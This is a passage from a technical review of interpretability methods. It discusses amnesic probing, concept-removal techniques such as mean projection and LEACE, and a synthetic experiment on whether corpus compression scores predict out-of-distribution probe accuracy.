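Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a readable feature that the output layer does not use. A probe detects them well above the baseline, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. They may still matter earlier in the network, since predictions got worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

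Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is unrelated to a feature's importance for the model. Their rank correlation is only about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87), but it depends heavily on how one scores the six features. For example, the probe's 93.5% accuracy for named entities is only 7 points above always giving the most common label. Using accuracy above that baseline raises the correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. Using raw probe accuracy but subtracting the damage done by random removal gives 0.58. (Both values are calculated from the table and are not in the paper.) Six features are too few to make any of these correlations reliable. The experiment shows that a high probe score does not guarantee use, but it can't show that probe scores are uninformative.

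### What else the removal destroys

Removing a feature can also remove others that are correlated with it. Suppose one activation carries a shortcut, another the target feature, and the two usually agree. A probe for the shortcut may give both equal weight. Projecting out its direction leaves only the difference between the two activations, so when they are equal, both features disappear. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the probe uses only the features needed for the main task. The first projection then damages those features and leaves the unwanted one intact. A drop in performance would look like evidence that the network relies on the unwanted feature, even though that feature was never removed.

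Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the model the correct value of the deleted feature as an extra input and retraining the output layer. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered fully. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, and when the words were hidden it reached 20%, against 57% before the removal. Removing the relations evidently destroyed other information too, as one would expect after deleting more than 700 directions. They also warn that the method removes only information that a linear classifier can find. When they deleted the part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, a probe on later layers could recover most of it.

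Newer methods remove less from the representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two of them with the original procedure. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. For 45 part-of-speech tags, it removes 45 directions, while the original procedure removes 585. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the feature. The test is more convincing when less unrelated information is removed, but removing one feature can still remove others that share a direction with it.

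Even a perfect removal experiment would show only what the model uses now. BERT's output layer ignores phrase boundaries when it predicts visible words, but a fine-tuned classifier could still use them. To test whether a readability score predicts later reliance, researchers would have to measure the score before fine-tuning and run the removal experiment afterward.

### Scoring a whole corpus instead of a feature

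*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, May 2026) reports another mismatch, but for a different kind of score. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data.) Li tested whether a corpus from which a model learns more structure also gives better representations for a later task. The compression score was essentially the negative of the lowest validation loss in pre-training, so a corpus that the model predicts better scores higher.

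Li generated two corpora of 64-token sequences. Each sequence has a long background pattern followed by six tokens that can contain a clue to a yes-or-no label. Corpus A has a highly repetitive background and a clue in 10% of sequences. Corpus B has a less regular background and a clue in 95%. Li pre-trained a four-layer transformer on each corpus, froze it, and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the label. Li then tested the probe on data with the same label rule but a different background.

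| Random seed | Compression score, A minus B | Probe accuracy, B minus A, points |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 |

The score ranked A first every time, while probe accuracy ranked B first in two of three seeds. When the clues were equally common in both corpora, the score still favoured A by 1.27, but the average gap in probe accuracy was almost zero. The score therefore mostly reflects the background, which is irrelevant to the label.

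The explanation for the accuracy gap is less certain. When the backgrounds were equal and only the clues differed, B's average lead was just 1.6 points, so the difference in clues does not fully explain the gap. The probe's training data also differed, with about 90% of the labels in A being random. Li repeated the test using only sequences with real clues, and B led in all three seeds, but this left roughly 5,000 training sequences for A and 47,500 for B.

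This result does not count against any of the four measures of extractability. Li's score summarises a whole corpus rather than a particular feature, whereas a code length for the clue would be measured on the relevant labels. The experiment also measured probe accuracy rather than reliance, since no model had to use one competing feature over another. It used small models on synthetic data, and Li presents it only as a counterexample to the claim that a corpus with more learnable structure always transfers better.
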